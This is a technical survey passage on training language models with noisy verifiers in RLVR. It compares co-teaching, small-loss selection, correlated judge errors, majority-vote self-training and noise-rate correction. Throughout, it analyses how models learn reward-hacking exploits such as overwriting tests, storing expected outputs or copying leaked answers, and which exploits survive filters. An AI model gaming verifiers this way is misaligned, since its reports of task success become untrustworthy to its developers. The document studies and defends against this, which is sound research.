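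Yang and colleagues tested small-loss selection in RLVR when half of the problems had wrong answer keys. These are average scores over six mathematics benchmarks for a model that scored 24.8% before training.

| Training | Active wrong keys | Inactive wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Small-loss selection | 18.1% | 36.6% |
| Random selection | 34.8% | 38.0% |

With active wrong keys, small-loss selection left the model worse than before training, while random selection did little damage. The experiment used the reinforcement learning loss, so the rule tended to choose prompts whose traces all pass or all fail, which provide no training signal. That makes the rule unsuitable for GRPO, but the experiment did not test ranking accepted traces by likelihood.

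Another of their comparisons is closer to such a test. When they ignored the answer keys and trained the model to make its own likely responses even more likely, the average fell to 18.6%. Without a verifier, nothing stopped the model from reinforcing its wrong answers, so rejection fine-tuning, which has one, should be less fragile. But a verifier offers no protection against an exploit it accepts, and a preference for likely traces also reinforces what the model already tends to produce. A penalty on confident predictions, similar to the one in DivideMix, improved the results with the two kinds of wrong key by 1.1 and 2.0 points.

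### Where small-loss selection could still help

The rule is more likely to work when the model that scores the traces does not use the exploit itself. In the first rounds of self-training, an exploit may still be rare, as in the first version of the ten-trace batch. An early copy of the model could also be used to score traces from later rounds, so that the loss on an exploit doesn't fall as the exploit spreads. This fails if the original model already used the exploit.

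Traces from another model give similar protection, since the model that scores them did not write them. An exploit that only the other model uses should have a high loss. Honest traces may also have a high loss because of the differences in style that *Hint Tuning* describes, so it would be safer to compare losses only among traces from the same source.

Selecting low-loss traces might also filter out errors that have little in common, but the loss before fine-tuning may not reveal them. The wrong programs in Zhang's leaky-test experiment were mistakes that the models already made before fine-tuning, so their loss might be similar to that of correct programs. A gap would have to develop during training. A pipeline could fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each half of the traces and measure its loss on the other half. As in the held-out test described earlier, an isolated error should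 keep its high loss, while a shared exploit would get a low one.

Ranking traces separately for each problem would reduce the bias against hard problems, because it would no longer compare their solutions with solutions to easy ones. It can't help when a problem has only one accepted trace, and when there are several, it would still rank a habitual exploit above an honest solution.

Before using the rule, developers could check whether it would favor exploits or honest solutions by inspecting a small sample of accepted traces from hard problems and comparing the losses of the two groups. At the 60% contamination rate of the earlier 1,000-prompt example, about six of ten such traces would be exploits. If the exploits have the smaller losses, the rule would select them. The check would need repeating in every round, since an exploit's loss falls as the model uses it more.

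## Co-teaching: two models that choose each other's training data

Co-teaching adds a second model to small-loss selection to keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. It works only if the two models make different mistakes, which is plausible for randomly mislabelled photographs but doubtful for reward-exploiting traces.

### The exchange

Han and colleagues train two networks, $f$ and $g$, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. On each batch, each network computes the loss of every example and selects the share with the smallest losses. The size of this share follows the same schedule as in single-network selection. Each network then updates its parameters on the examples the other selected.

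Han and colleagues swap the data because they expect different starting weights to lead to different decision boundaries, so that the networks filter out different errors. Suppose $f$ has begun to fit a wrong label. If $f$ chose its own data, it would train on that example again and fit it more closely. In co-teaching, $f$ passes the example to $g$, which has probably not fitted it. Networks are slow to fit isolated errors, so one update should change $g$ little, and $g$ is unlikely to pass the example back. Han and colleagues compare this to students who overlook mistakes in their own exam papers but find them in a classmate's. They offer the argument as an intuition and leave the theory to future work.

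Co-teaching grew out of co-training, an older method for learning from mostly unlabelled data. Co-training requires two independent sets of features for each example, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it. Co-teaching drops this requirement and relies on random starting weights to make the networks differ.

Han and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on small image classifiers, using the two kinds of artificial noise from the previous section. Pair flips change labels to one other class, while symmetric flips spread them evenly over the others. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

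| Dataset and noise | Standard training | One network, small-loss selection | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 45% pair flips | 56.52 | 80.88 | 87.63 |
| MNIST, 50% symmetric flips | 66.05 | 90.05 | 91.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair flips | 49.50 | 58.14 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric flips | 48.87 | 71.10 | 74.02 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair flips | 31.99 | 31.60 | 34.81 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric flips | 25.21 | 39.00 | 41.37 |

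Most of the improvement under symmetric noise came from small-loss selection, and the second network added only one to three points. Under pair flips on CIFAR-10, it added 14.5 points. This is mildly encouraging for using co-teaching against exploits, which also follow a pattern. But honest traces counteract an exploit less directly than correct labels counteract flipped ones.

The gains are smaller on naturally occurring errors. In *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) report that standard training scored 67.2% and co-teaching 69.2% on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with labels from shopping websites. Because co-teaching needs both networks to be reliable before they choose data for each other, they first trained two networks separately until they converged, using a regularizer that favours compact representations,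 and then switched to co-teaching. The switch raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.9%, although the second figure comes from combining both networks' predictions, which often helps by itself. Both networks started from the same pretrained weights, so shared pretraining doesn't necessarily make a peer useless.

### How much a second model can catch

Suppose 1,000 accepted traces include 100 exploits, and each of two models fails to filter out 20 of them. In ordinary co-teaching, each model then receives 20 exploits from the other, whether or not they make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, a model would have kept only about 4 of the 20 exploits it receives and filtered out the other 16. If they always make the same mistakes, it would have kept all 20 anyway, so the exchange achieves nothing.

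A stricter variant keeps a trace only if both models select it. If each model misses a share $m$ of the exploits and the correlation between their misses is $\varphi$, the share that survives is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\varphi\,m(1-m).$$

With $m=0.2$, 4% of the exploits survive if the misses are independent, and $0.04+0.6\times0.16$, or 13.6%, if their correlation is 0.6.

The strict variant also discards honest traces. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 10% of the 900 honest ones, with the same correlation as for exploits.

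| Filter | Honest traces kept | Exploits kept | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Two models, independent mistakes | 729 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Two models, correlation 0.6 | 778 | 14 | 1.7% |

Adding more models doesn't help much if the correlation comes from exploits that all of them miss. For example, a correlation of 0.6 arises if both models always miss the same 13% of exploits and each misses a random 8% of the rest. A third such model would lower the share of exploits that survive only from 13.6% to 13.1%, and adding more could never bring it below 13%. If the misses were independent, a third model would lower that share from 4% to 0.8%. The exploits that survive every filter would be the ones all the models have adopted, probably because they work on many problems, and training spreads those exploits most easily.

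### Two copies of one base model

The miss rate would be higher than 20% for an exploit that has become a habit. In the ten-trace example from the previous section, both habitual exploits had smaller losses than any honest trace. A second copy of the model with the same habit would rank them first too, and each copy would pass both exploits to the other.

Two copies of a language model usually start with the same weights, and so with the same tendencies to guess, copy and hard-code answers. They differ only through random sampling and the order of the training data. If they also train against the same verifier, they earn reward from the same loophole. Egashira and colleagues provoked plateaus and collapses that recurred across random seeds, as we would expect if the copies learn the same exploit.

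Chance matters more when a trigger is hard to find. In the yes-or-no judge experiment described earlier, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Of the 45 possible pairs of these runs, 25 contain one collapsed run, 10 contain two and 10 contain none. A second copy could therefore have been informative in more than half of the pairs.

But the exchange works in both directions. If only one copy has collapsed, the honest copy would probably give empty outputs a high loss and stop sending them to the collapsed copy, but the collapsed copy would give them a tiny loss and send them to the honest one. Ordinary co-teaching could spread an exploit from one model to the other, while the strict variant would block it as long as one copy stayed honest. Han and colleagues had less reason to worry about errors spreading this way, because an isolated wrong label does little damage when it reaches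 the other network.

### How correlated models' mistakes are

No experiment described here measures how often two models miss the same exploit traces. The closest evidence comes from language models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391.

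A standard formula from survey sampling converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\varphi$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

Nine judges count as 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent votes, and even an unlimited number at this correlation would count as only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

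When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, which is a problem for a filter that keeps whatever all models accept. Some of the correlation arises because all judges err more on hard questions. But difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human annotators, accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94% in the main analysis, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions.

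Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. Errors had an average correlation of 0.389 for pairs from different families, against about 0.44 for pairs from the same family, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. The judges were assessing short, sometimes ambiguous sentences, so these figures don't transfer directly to exploits. In the earlier example, 10.3% of exploits would get past both trace filters if the filters had a correlation of 0.39.

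Errors are also correlated when one verifier scores several attempts at the same problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) sampled eight attempts at each of about 25,000 mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The correlation of verifier errors within a group was 0.53, so by the same formula eight attempts are equivalent to 1.70 independent ones. Errors clustered most for answers containing roots, intervals or symbolic expressions, and hardly at all for answers with units. An unfinished run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave a higher correlation, 0.66.

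Xin warns that shared problem difficulty may explain part of this, and the checkers were rule-based, which usually err by rejecting correct answers. The measurement therefore provides little direct evidence about exploits. Still, it suggests that drawing more attempts from the same model and scoring them with the same verifier is a much weaker cross-check than the number of attempts implies.

### A model as its own peer

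Majority-vote self-training is an extreme case of this, in which samples from one model serve as one another's peers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without an answer key. The model wrote 32 attempts at each problem, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one.

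This worked well at first. With each of three training sets, the model's best score on held-out competition problems was about twice its score before training. With two of these sets, it essentially matched the best results of training on correct answer keys. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, performance peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement.

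The early success is possible even when the majority is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers tend to be scattered, so most of them don't match even a wrong majority and correctly earn nothing. If eight attempts are all wrong and three of them agree, the vote wrongly rewards those three and correctly rejects the other five. If training then makes all eight agree on a wrong answer, the vote wrongly rewards them all. Agreement therefore becomes a worse measure of correctness as the model's answers converge. In another run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

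Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of DAPO. Choosing these problems by how often the model's attempts agreed, which requires no answer key, worked about as well as choosing them by its true success rate. The model improved over three passes through the data and performed comparably to one trained on the full set with correct keys. On easy problems the majority is more often right, and learning to solve them is less difficult relative to learning to give one answer to everything. Agreement would be a risky way to choose easy problems if the model already had an exploit that gave consistent answers, because the exploited problems would look easy.

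Training also stayed stable when the majority answers came from a frozen copy of the original model, and the results were similar to the best from the continuously updated version. The frozen copy's mistakes still enter training, but the model can no longer change the labels by changing its own outputs. This supports the earlier suggestion to score traces with an early copy, though freezing doesn't always prevent exploitation. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model learned to exploit a frozen scorer of model confidence after about 100 steps, sooner than it exploited the continuously updated version.

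Self-agreement works better alongside an answer key than in place of one, even if half of the key is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that majority-vote training without a key averaged 36.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, about the same as ordinary training with a key that was half wrong. Their Online Label Refinement, which combines such a key with the model's own votes, scored 5 points higher when the key's wrong answers were active and 8 points higher when they were inactive.

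### Co-rewarding and collaborative reward modelling

Two recent methods apply the idea of co-teaching to language models. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to stabilise majority-vote training and has two main versions. In the first, another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. The second, for which the paper cites co-teaching as an inspiration, adds a teacher whose weights are a slowly moving average of the trained model's weights. The teacher's majority answer is the label, so a sudden change in the model's behaviour affects the labels only gradually.

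The teacher version was more reliable, as it didn't collapse on either training set, while the rephrasing version collapsed on one of them, DAPO. These are results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DAPO, in percent.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2 | 71.2 |
| Own majority vote | 64.1 | 73.4 |
| Majority vote on rephrased questions | 75.9 | 73.8 |
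| Majority vote of the slow teacher | 91.9 | 77.8 |
| Correct answer key | 85.1 | 83.6 |

Training on the teacher's labels beat training on the correct answer key for easy word problems, but not for harder competition problems. An ablation also suggests that most of the benefit of rephrasing comes from the additional questions rather than from exchanging labels. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the other dataset, ordinary majority voting scored 89.8% on GSM8K. Adding the rephrased questions without exchanging labels raised this to 93.5%, and also exchanging labels raised it to 93.7%.

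Neither version checks the reasoning in a trace, so a model can copy a leaked correct answer and still match the label, whether the label comes from a rephrased question or from the teacher. Zhang and colleagues mainly prevent the collapse that occurs when a model supplies its own labels, a problem that rejection fine-tuning with an external verifier doesn't have.

Collaborative reward modelling is closer to the original algorithm. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, with the better one labelled, and then scores new responses. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains two reward models, each selecting low-loss pairs for the other to train on. It also orders the data from easy to hard in every epoch, so that neither model falls far behind the other. With 40% of the training labels randomly flipped, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of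 reward models, from 64.4% to 74.4%.

| Training with 40% random flips | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 64.4% |
| Easy-to-hard order, each model selects its own data | 67.6% |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 71.5% |
| Models select for each other, no special order | 72.3% |
| Models select for each other, easy-to-hard order | 74.4% |

Self-selection did worse than no filtering at all, which supports Han and colleagues' warning about models that choose their own data. With no artificial flips, the gain over standard training was slightly larger, at 11.1 points, so the method also seems to help with human annotators' errors. Averaging two separately trained reward models achieved only a small part of that gain.

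Pairing models from different families gave no consistent advantage. At about 3 billion parameters per model, a Llama and a Qwen model scored 78.8% together, compared with 77.6% for two Llama models and 77.2% for two Qwen models. Among larger models, a mixed pair scored 85.1%, below the 86.2% of two Qwen models. But the errors Zhang and colleagues studied were random flips that the reward models had no part in creating, so two similar models had no particular reason to miss the same ones. The experiments show that peers can help language models with such noise. They don't test peers that have both learned the same exploit.

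### What a useful peer would need

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) observes that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. A peer model used to filter exploits would therefore need to be independent of its partner in more than its random seed.

The simplest source of difference between the two models is their pretraining. Models differ in whether they exploit at all. Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% for 13 leading models on the same kind of automatically graded tool-use tasks, and in one coding experiment a Llama model resisted an exploit that similar-sized Qwen models learned. This is compatible with Kohli's finding that judges from different families make similar mistakes. Two models can misread the same sentence because they learned from similar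 text, while only one of them has learned to overwrite a test file. A developer should therefore choose a peer based on whether it uses the exploit, since belonging to a different model family is weak evidence that it doesn't. The peer's losses would again be comparable only among traces from the same source, because styles differ.

Another option is to train each model against a different verifier. For example, one model could be rewarded on half of a test suite and the other on the remaining half. A program that stores the expected outputs for the first half would pass those tests but usually fail the others, so the second model would rarely be rewarded for writing it. But the verifiers have to differ in what they check. When Xin replaced one rule-based answer checker with another, at most 0.83% of groups contained an attempt whose training signal changed sign. Two answer matchers would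 also both accept a correct answer that was leaked or guessed.

For those cases, the peer needs different information. If its prompt omits the leaked answer, its loss should be high where the trace gives a number without deriving it. This brings back co-training's original requirement of two separate views of each example. It works only if the developer can produce a version of the prompt without the leak, and it doesn't help with answers that both models memorized in pretraining.

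Even a small amount of outside information can be effective. Gupta and Joshi report that correct labels for 20% of the problems kept self-agreement training from collapsing when researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, using a formal proof checker to test the majority answer worked almost as well as using a correct answer key. For one model, the averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56. The proof checker supplies evidence that the model can't change by agreeing with itself, but it checks only the answer, so a copied answer would still pass.

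## Estimating the noise rates and correcting for them

Developers can also use a small set of trusted labels to measure how often the verifier errs, and adjust the training objective for those errors. They keep every example and don't have to identify which labels are wrong, because the correction requires only the probability of each kind of error. Those probabilities can change during training when the errors come from exploits.

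### Corrections for a known matrix

Suppose annotators label 30% of deer as horses but never mislabel a horse. With a row for each true class and a column for each observed label, deer first, the transition matrix is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to correct a loss for known error rates when there are two classes. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues extended this method to any number of classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016). They called the extension backward correction and also proposed an alternative, forward correction.

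Backward correction trains the network on $T^{-1}\ell$ instead of $\ell$, the list of its losses for each possible label. Averaging over the label errors multiplies this list by $T$, and $T\,T^{-1}\ell=\ell$, so the expected loss is the same as with clean labels. Suppose a photograph of a deer is labeled "deer" with probability 0.7 and "horse" with probability 0.3, and the network is 90% confident that it shows a deer. The ordinary losses are 0.105 for "deer" and 2.303 for "horse", and the corrected ones are −0.836 and 2.303. The corrected loss averages 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss with the clean label. Individual corrected losses can be negative, and they become very large when $T$ is close to having no inverse. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing $T$ with the identity matrix, which represents no noise, before inverting it.

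Forward correction adjusts the network's predictions for label noise before comparing them with the observed label. If the network is 90% confident in "deer", the adjusted predictions, $T^\top\hat p$, are 63% for "deer" and 37% for "horse", because some deer are mislabeled as horses. The loss for a mistaken "horse" label falls from 2.30 to 0.99, so training pushes the network less toward fitting it. The guarantee is weaker than for backward correction. The best possible network is the same as with clean labels, but the loss of any other network can differ. Forward correction still did better in the experiments of Patrini and colleagues, where the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness was the estimate of $T$.

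A network can still memorize wrong labels after forward correction. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes a lower limit on the training loss, because noisy labels can't be predicted perfectly. For example, if 20% of the labels in a two-class problem flip at random, an average loss below about 0.50 is a sign that the network has begun to fit the flips.

### Estimating the matrix

A trusted set lets us estimate the noise rates by counting. If a verifier accepts 4 of 200 traces that experts judged bad, its estimated false-positive rate is 2%.

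Patrini and colleagues also give a method that needs no trusted labels. It relies on anchor points, examples that certainly belong to one class. If a network trained on the noisy labels gives an image that is clearly a deer a 70% chance of the label "deer" and a 30% chance of "horse", those two numbers are the first row of $T$. The method assumes that anchor points exist, that the network predicts noisy labels accurately, and that label errors depend only on the true class. *Dual T* (2020) describes the anchor-point assumption as widely adopted.

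For a verifier, an anchor point is a trace that is certainly good or certainly bad. If errors depend only on the true class, any such bad traces can be used to estimate the false-positive rate. Exploits break this assumption. A judge that approves a lone colon may reject every ordinary wrong answer, so the estimate could be almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on which bad traces are in the sample.

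Without anchor points or trusted labels, several matrices may fit the data equally well. Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of a model's traces. The model may solve 40% of the problems and have a perfect verifier, or it may solve only 20% and have a verifier that accepts all the good traces and a quarter of the bad ones. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out that, in general, different combinations of a matrix and true-label probabilities can produce the same noisy labels. The problem is worse when the matrix varies from example to example. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that such a matrix can be split into two factors, and which factor is the noise can't be determined from the data.

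The matrix is identifiable when only one matrix fits the distribution of the observed labels. Liu, Cheng and Zhang studied when this holds, building on earlier identifiability results by Kruskal, according to *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023). They found that identifying the matrix for individual examples generally requires several noisy labels per example, unless other assumptions substitute for them.

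Suppose $K$ verifiers judge each trace, and their errors are independent given whether the trace is good. The $2K+1$ unknowns are two error rates per verifier and the share of good traces. We observe the frequencies of the $2^K$ possible patterns of verdicts, which must add up to one, so only $2^K - 1$ of them can vary freely.

| Verifiers | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
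| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

Three verifiers are therefore enough, provided that each is informative. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout gives the same frequencies, but assuming that the verifiers are better than chance resolves this ambiguity.

Shared exploits violate the independence assumption. If a prompt leaks the correct answer, three different answer matchers will all accept a trace that copies it. The calculation counts their agreement as evidence that the trace is good, so it underestimates the false-positive rate for reward-exploiting traces.

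More recent estimators depend on similar assumptions. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that errors depend only on the true class and that each label is most likely to be observed when it is the true one. For a verifier, the second condition is the same as $J>0$. The paper notes that the first assumption has worked in practice even where noise may vary between examples. But errors that a model learns to cause are harder to tolerate than ordinary variation between examples.

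### The corrected reward

For a verifier with false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the average proxy reward of a trace with true reward $r^*$ is $\rho^++Jr^*$, where $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, as derived earlier. Solving for $r^*$ suggests the corrected reward

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{J}.$$

Its average is

$$\mathbb E[\hat r\mid r^*]=\frac{\rho^++Jr^*-\rho^+}{J}=r^*,$$

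so it is an unbiased estimate of the true reward if the errors are class-conditional and the rates are right. This is backward correction applied to the rewards 0 and 1. An accepted trace earns $(1-\rho^+)/J$ and a rejected one earns $-\rho^+/J$.

The corrected reward is unbiased, but its variance is high when $J$ is small. With $\rho^+=0.4$ and $\rho^-=0.5$, an accepted trace gets a reward of 6 and a rejected one gets −4. The average reward is still 1 for good traces and 0 for bad ones, but the reward of a single trace has a standard deviation of about 5, so the model needs many more samples to learn from it.

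GRPO's normalization cancels the correction. Suppose the verifier accepts one trace in a group of four, with $\rho^+=0.2$ and $\rho^-=0.1$. The corrected rewards are 1.14 for the accepted trace and −0.29 for the others. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 and −0.58, the same scores as the uncorrected rewards. Any reward that is a positive multiple of the verdict plus a constant has this problem. A correction must therefore come after the normalization or change the normalization.

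El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues do the latter in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. One version follows Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, which they get by computing the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that comes from verifier errors.

The Dr. GRPO version is simpler than it looks. Subtracting the mean removes the constant $\rho^+$, so what remains is

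$$\hat r_i-\operatorname{mean}(\hat r)=\frac{\tilde r_i-\operatorname{mean}(\tilde r)}{J}.$$

If the correction uses a single pair of noise rates for all prompts, it multiplies every training signal by the same number, so it never changes which traces training favours. If training also penalizes drift from the starting model, the correction is equivalent, apart from an overall scale, to multiplying the weight of that penalty by $J$. This can help because random noise weakens the reward relative to the penalty, but a developer could make the same change by tuning the penalty, without estimating the noise rates.

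### Results with class-conditional noise

Spending more computation may not replace correcting for noise, even though, in theory, random noise mostly slows learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added false positives and false negatives to the rewards of two small Qwen models on GSM8K. The resulting gap in accuracy persisted even when the models wrote many more traces per prompt.

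El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped rewards at known rates. With $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.2$, correction raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.4% to 71.2%. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, it raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%, still far below the 74.3% reached with clean rewards. The correction was unbiased in both cases, but the signal was much noisier in the second, where $J=0.1$.

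They then used existing reward models as verifiers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training data and made half of the answers wrong by changing numbers. On GSM8K, for the Dr. GRPO version, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones, while a Llama-based reward model accepted 21.6% and rejected 32.4%.

| Trained model | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
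|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-based | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-based | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | 52.5 | 59.2 |

The gains on a programming task were only 1.5 and 0.1 points. The reward model accepted 53% of the wrong programs, so $J$ was 0.24.

These gains are consistent in direction, but their size is uncertain. In one comparison, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but kept the usual division by the standard deviation. The algebra above shows that this correction should change nothing, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The differences must come from chance or implementation details. In another run, correction raised the Llama model to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with clean rewards. They suggest that the correction may act as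 regularization, but chance could also explain the result. Gupta and Joshi list this study among those whose central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of model and judge. They also point out that the training left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected baseline by about 6 points, so part of the loss from noise may be due to the training setup.

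Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive both a backward and a forward correction for RLVR. Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. To see how this is possible, give every accepted trace the weight $\rho^-$ and every rejected trace the weight $-(1-\rho^-)$. The average weight of a good trace is

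$$(1-\rho^-)\rho^--\rho^-(1-\rho^-)=0,$$

and the average weight of a bad trace is

$$\rho^+\rho^--(1-\rho^+)(1-\rho^-)=-J.$$

Good traces therefore score $J$ higher than bad ones on average, so the expected update points in the same direction as with clean rewards. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the update. Because computing these weights doesn't involve dividing by $J$, they also avoid the very large rewards that make backward correction noisy.

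Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some rejected traces. Gupta and Joshi put the share at about 10% of rejections. They report that, with a verifier that rejected correct answers in certain formats, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the improvement over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

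Cai and colleagues' estimator suits rule-based checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers. It can't detect exploits, because exploits are accepted traces and the second model receives only rejected ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either group's correction against an exploitable false positive.

### Wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes

The closest test used wrong answer keys. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on problems where half of the keys were wrong answers that the model itself had produced. They used the true noise rate for forward correction, so estimation error could not explain a failure. They also tried four other modified training algorithms. None of the five beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark,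 and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO with clean data.

The error rates on individual problems may explain this. When a problem's key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so $\rho^-$ is 1 on that problem. Suppose half of the keys are wrong, 30% of the bad traces on those problems give the key's answer, and good and bad traces are equally common in both halves.

| Problems | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ |
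|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong key | 0.30 | 1 | −0.30 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

On half of the problems the reward favours the wrong answer, and dividing by 0.35 makes that signal almost three times as strong. The correction appears safe only because the overall $J$ is positive. Forward correction with a single rate has the same limitation, because it gives an accepted trace a higher weight than a rejected one on every problem. A correction would have to reverse the reward on the affected problems, which requires knowing which ones they are.

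When all the keys were wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean data, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. Yet its rewards were 149% higher on average than those of the model trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang attribute the higher rewards to the origin of the wrong keys, which were answers the model already tended to give.

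The same problem occurred with human errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected versions. The models trained on the original scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Forward correction didn't help consistently, and one model did significantly worse with it than with plain GRPO.

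### The dispute over robustness

Zhu and Kang's results contradict earlier claims that RLVR tolerates very noisy data. Shao and colleagues had trained on answers that were supposedly all wrong, and accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of that achieved with clean data. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise that two forms of an answer were equivalent.

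They therefore rechecked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all valid answers to each problem, a symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong keys with that list, and GPT-5 judged the remaining keys for equivalence. This removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems. The first inspection had found a much higher share of correct keys, eight in 20, so the dataset may still contain some, although a final manual check of 100 GPT-5 judgements found no errors.

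Some of the supposedly wrong keys were correct, which explains part of the earlier result, but probably not all of it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the benchmark during training, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A large gain on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from its rewards. Zhu and Kang used the same model, but their tests included competition problems released after the model, and their database experiments used other models.

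Lv and colleagues' evidence of robustness, described earlier, comes from random flips. Zhu and Kang object that rule-based verifiers are deterministic, so random flips are a poor model of their errors. The objection applies equally to the experiments in which correction worked best, because they also used random noise.

### A stale estimate

Suppose developers measure a verifier before training and find that it accepts 2% of bad traces ($\rho^+=0.02$) and rejects 10% of good ones ($\rho^-=0.10$). Then $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-=0.88$, and the corrected reward is $0.98/0.88\approx1.11$ for an accepted trace and $-0.02/0.88\approx-0.02$ for a rejected one. The average reward is 1 for good traces and 0 for bad ones, as intended.

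Now suppose the false positives come from an exploit that the verifier always accepts, and that 2% of the model's bad traces use it. The estimate is accurate, but the exploit still earns 1.11 every time, while a good trace earns only 1 on average because the verifier rejects one in ten. Training therefore favours the exploit from the start. The average for bad traces is still 0 and doesn't reveal the problem, because the few exploits that earn 1.11 are offset by many ordinary mistakes that earn −0.02.

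As training makes the exploit more common, the verifier accepts more of the bad traces. If it eventually accepts 95% of them, the true value of $J$ is $1-0.95-0.10=-0.05$, but the correction still uses the old rates.

| | Before training | After the model learns the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| True false-positive rate | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| True $J$ | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| Corrected reward for an accepted trace | 1.11 | 1.11 |
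| Average corrected reward, good traces | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average corrected reward, bad traces | 0.00 | 1.06 |

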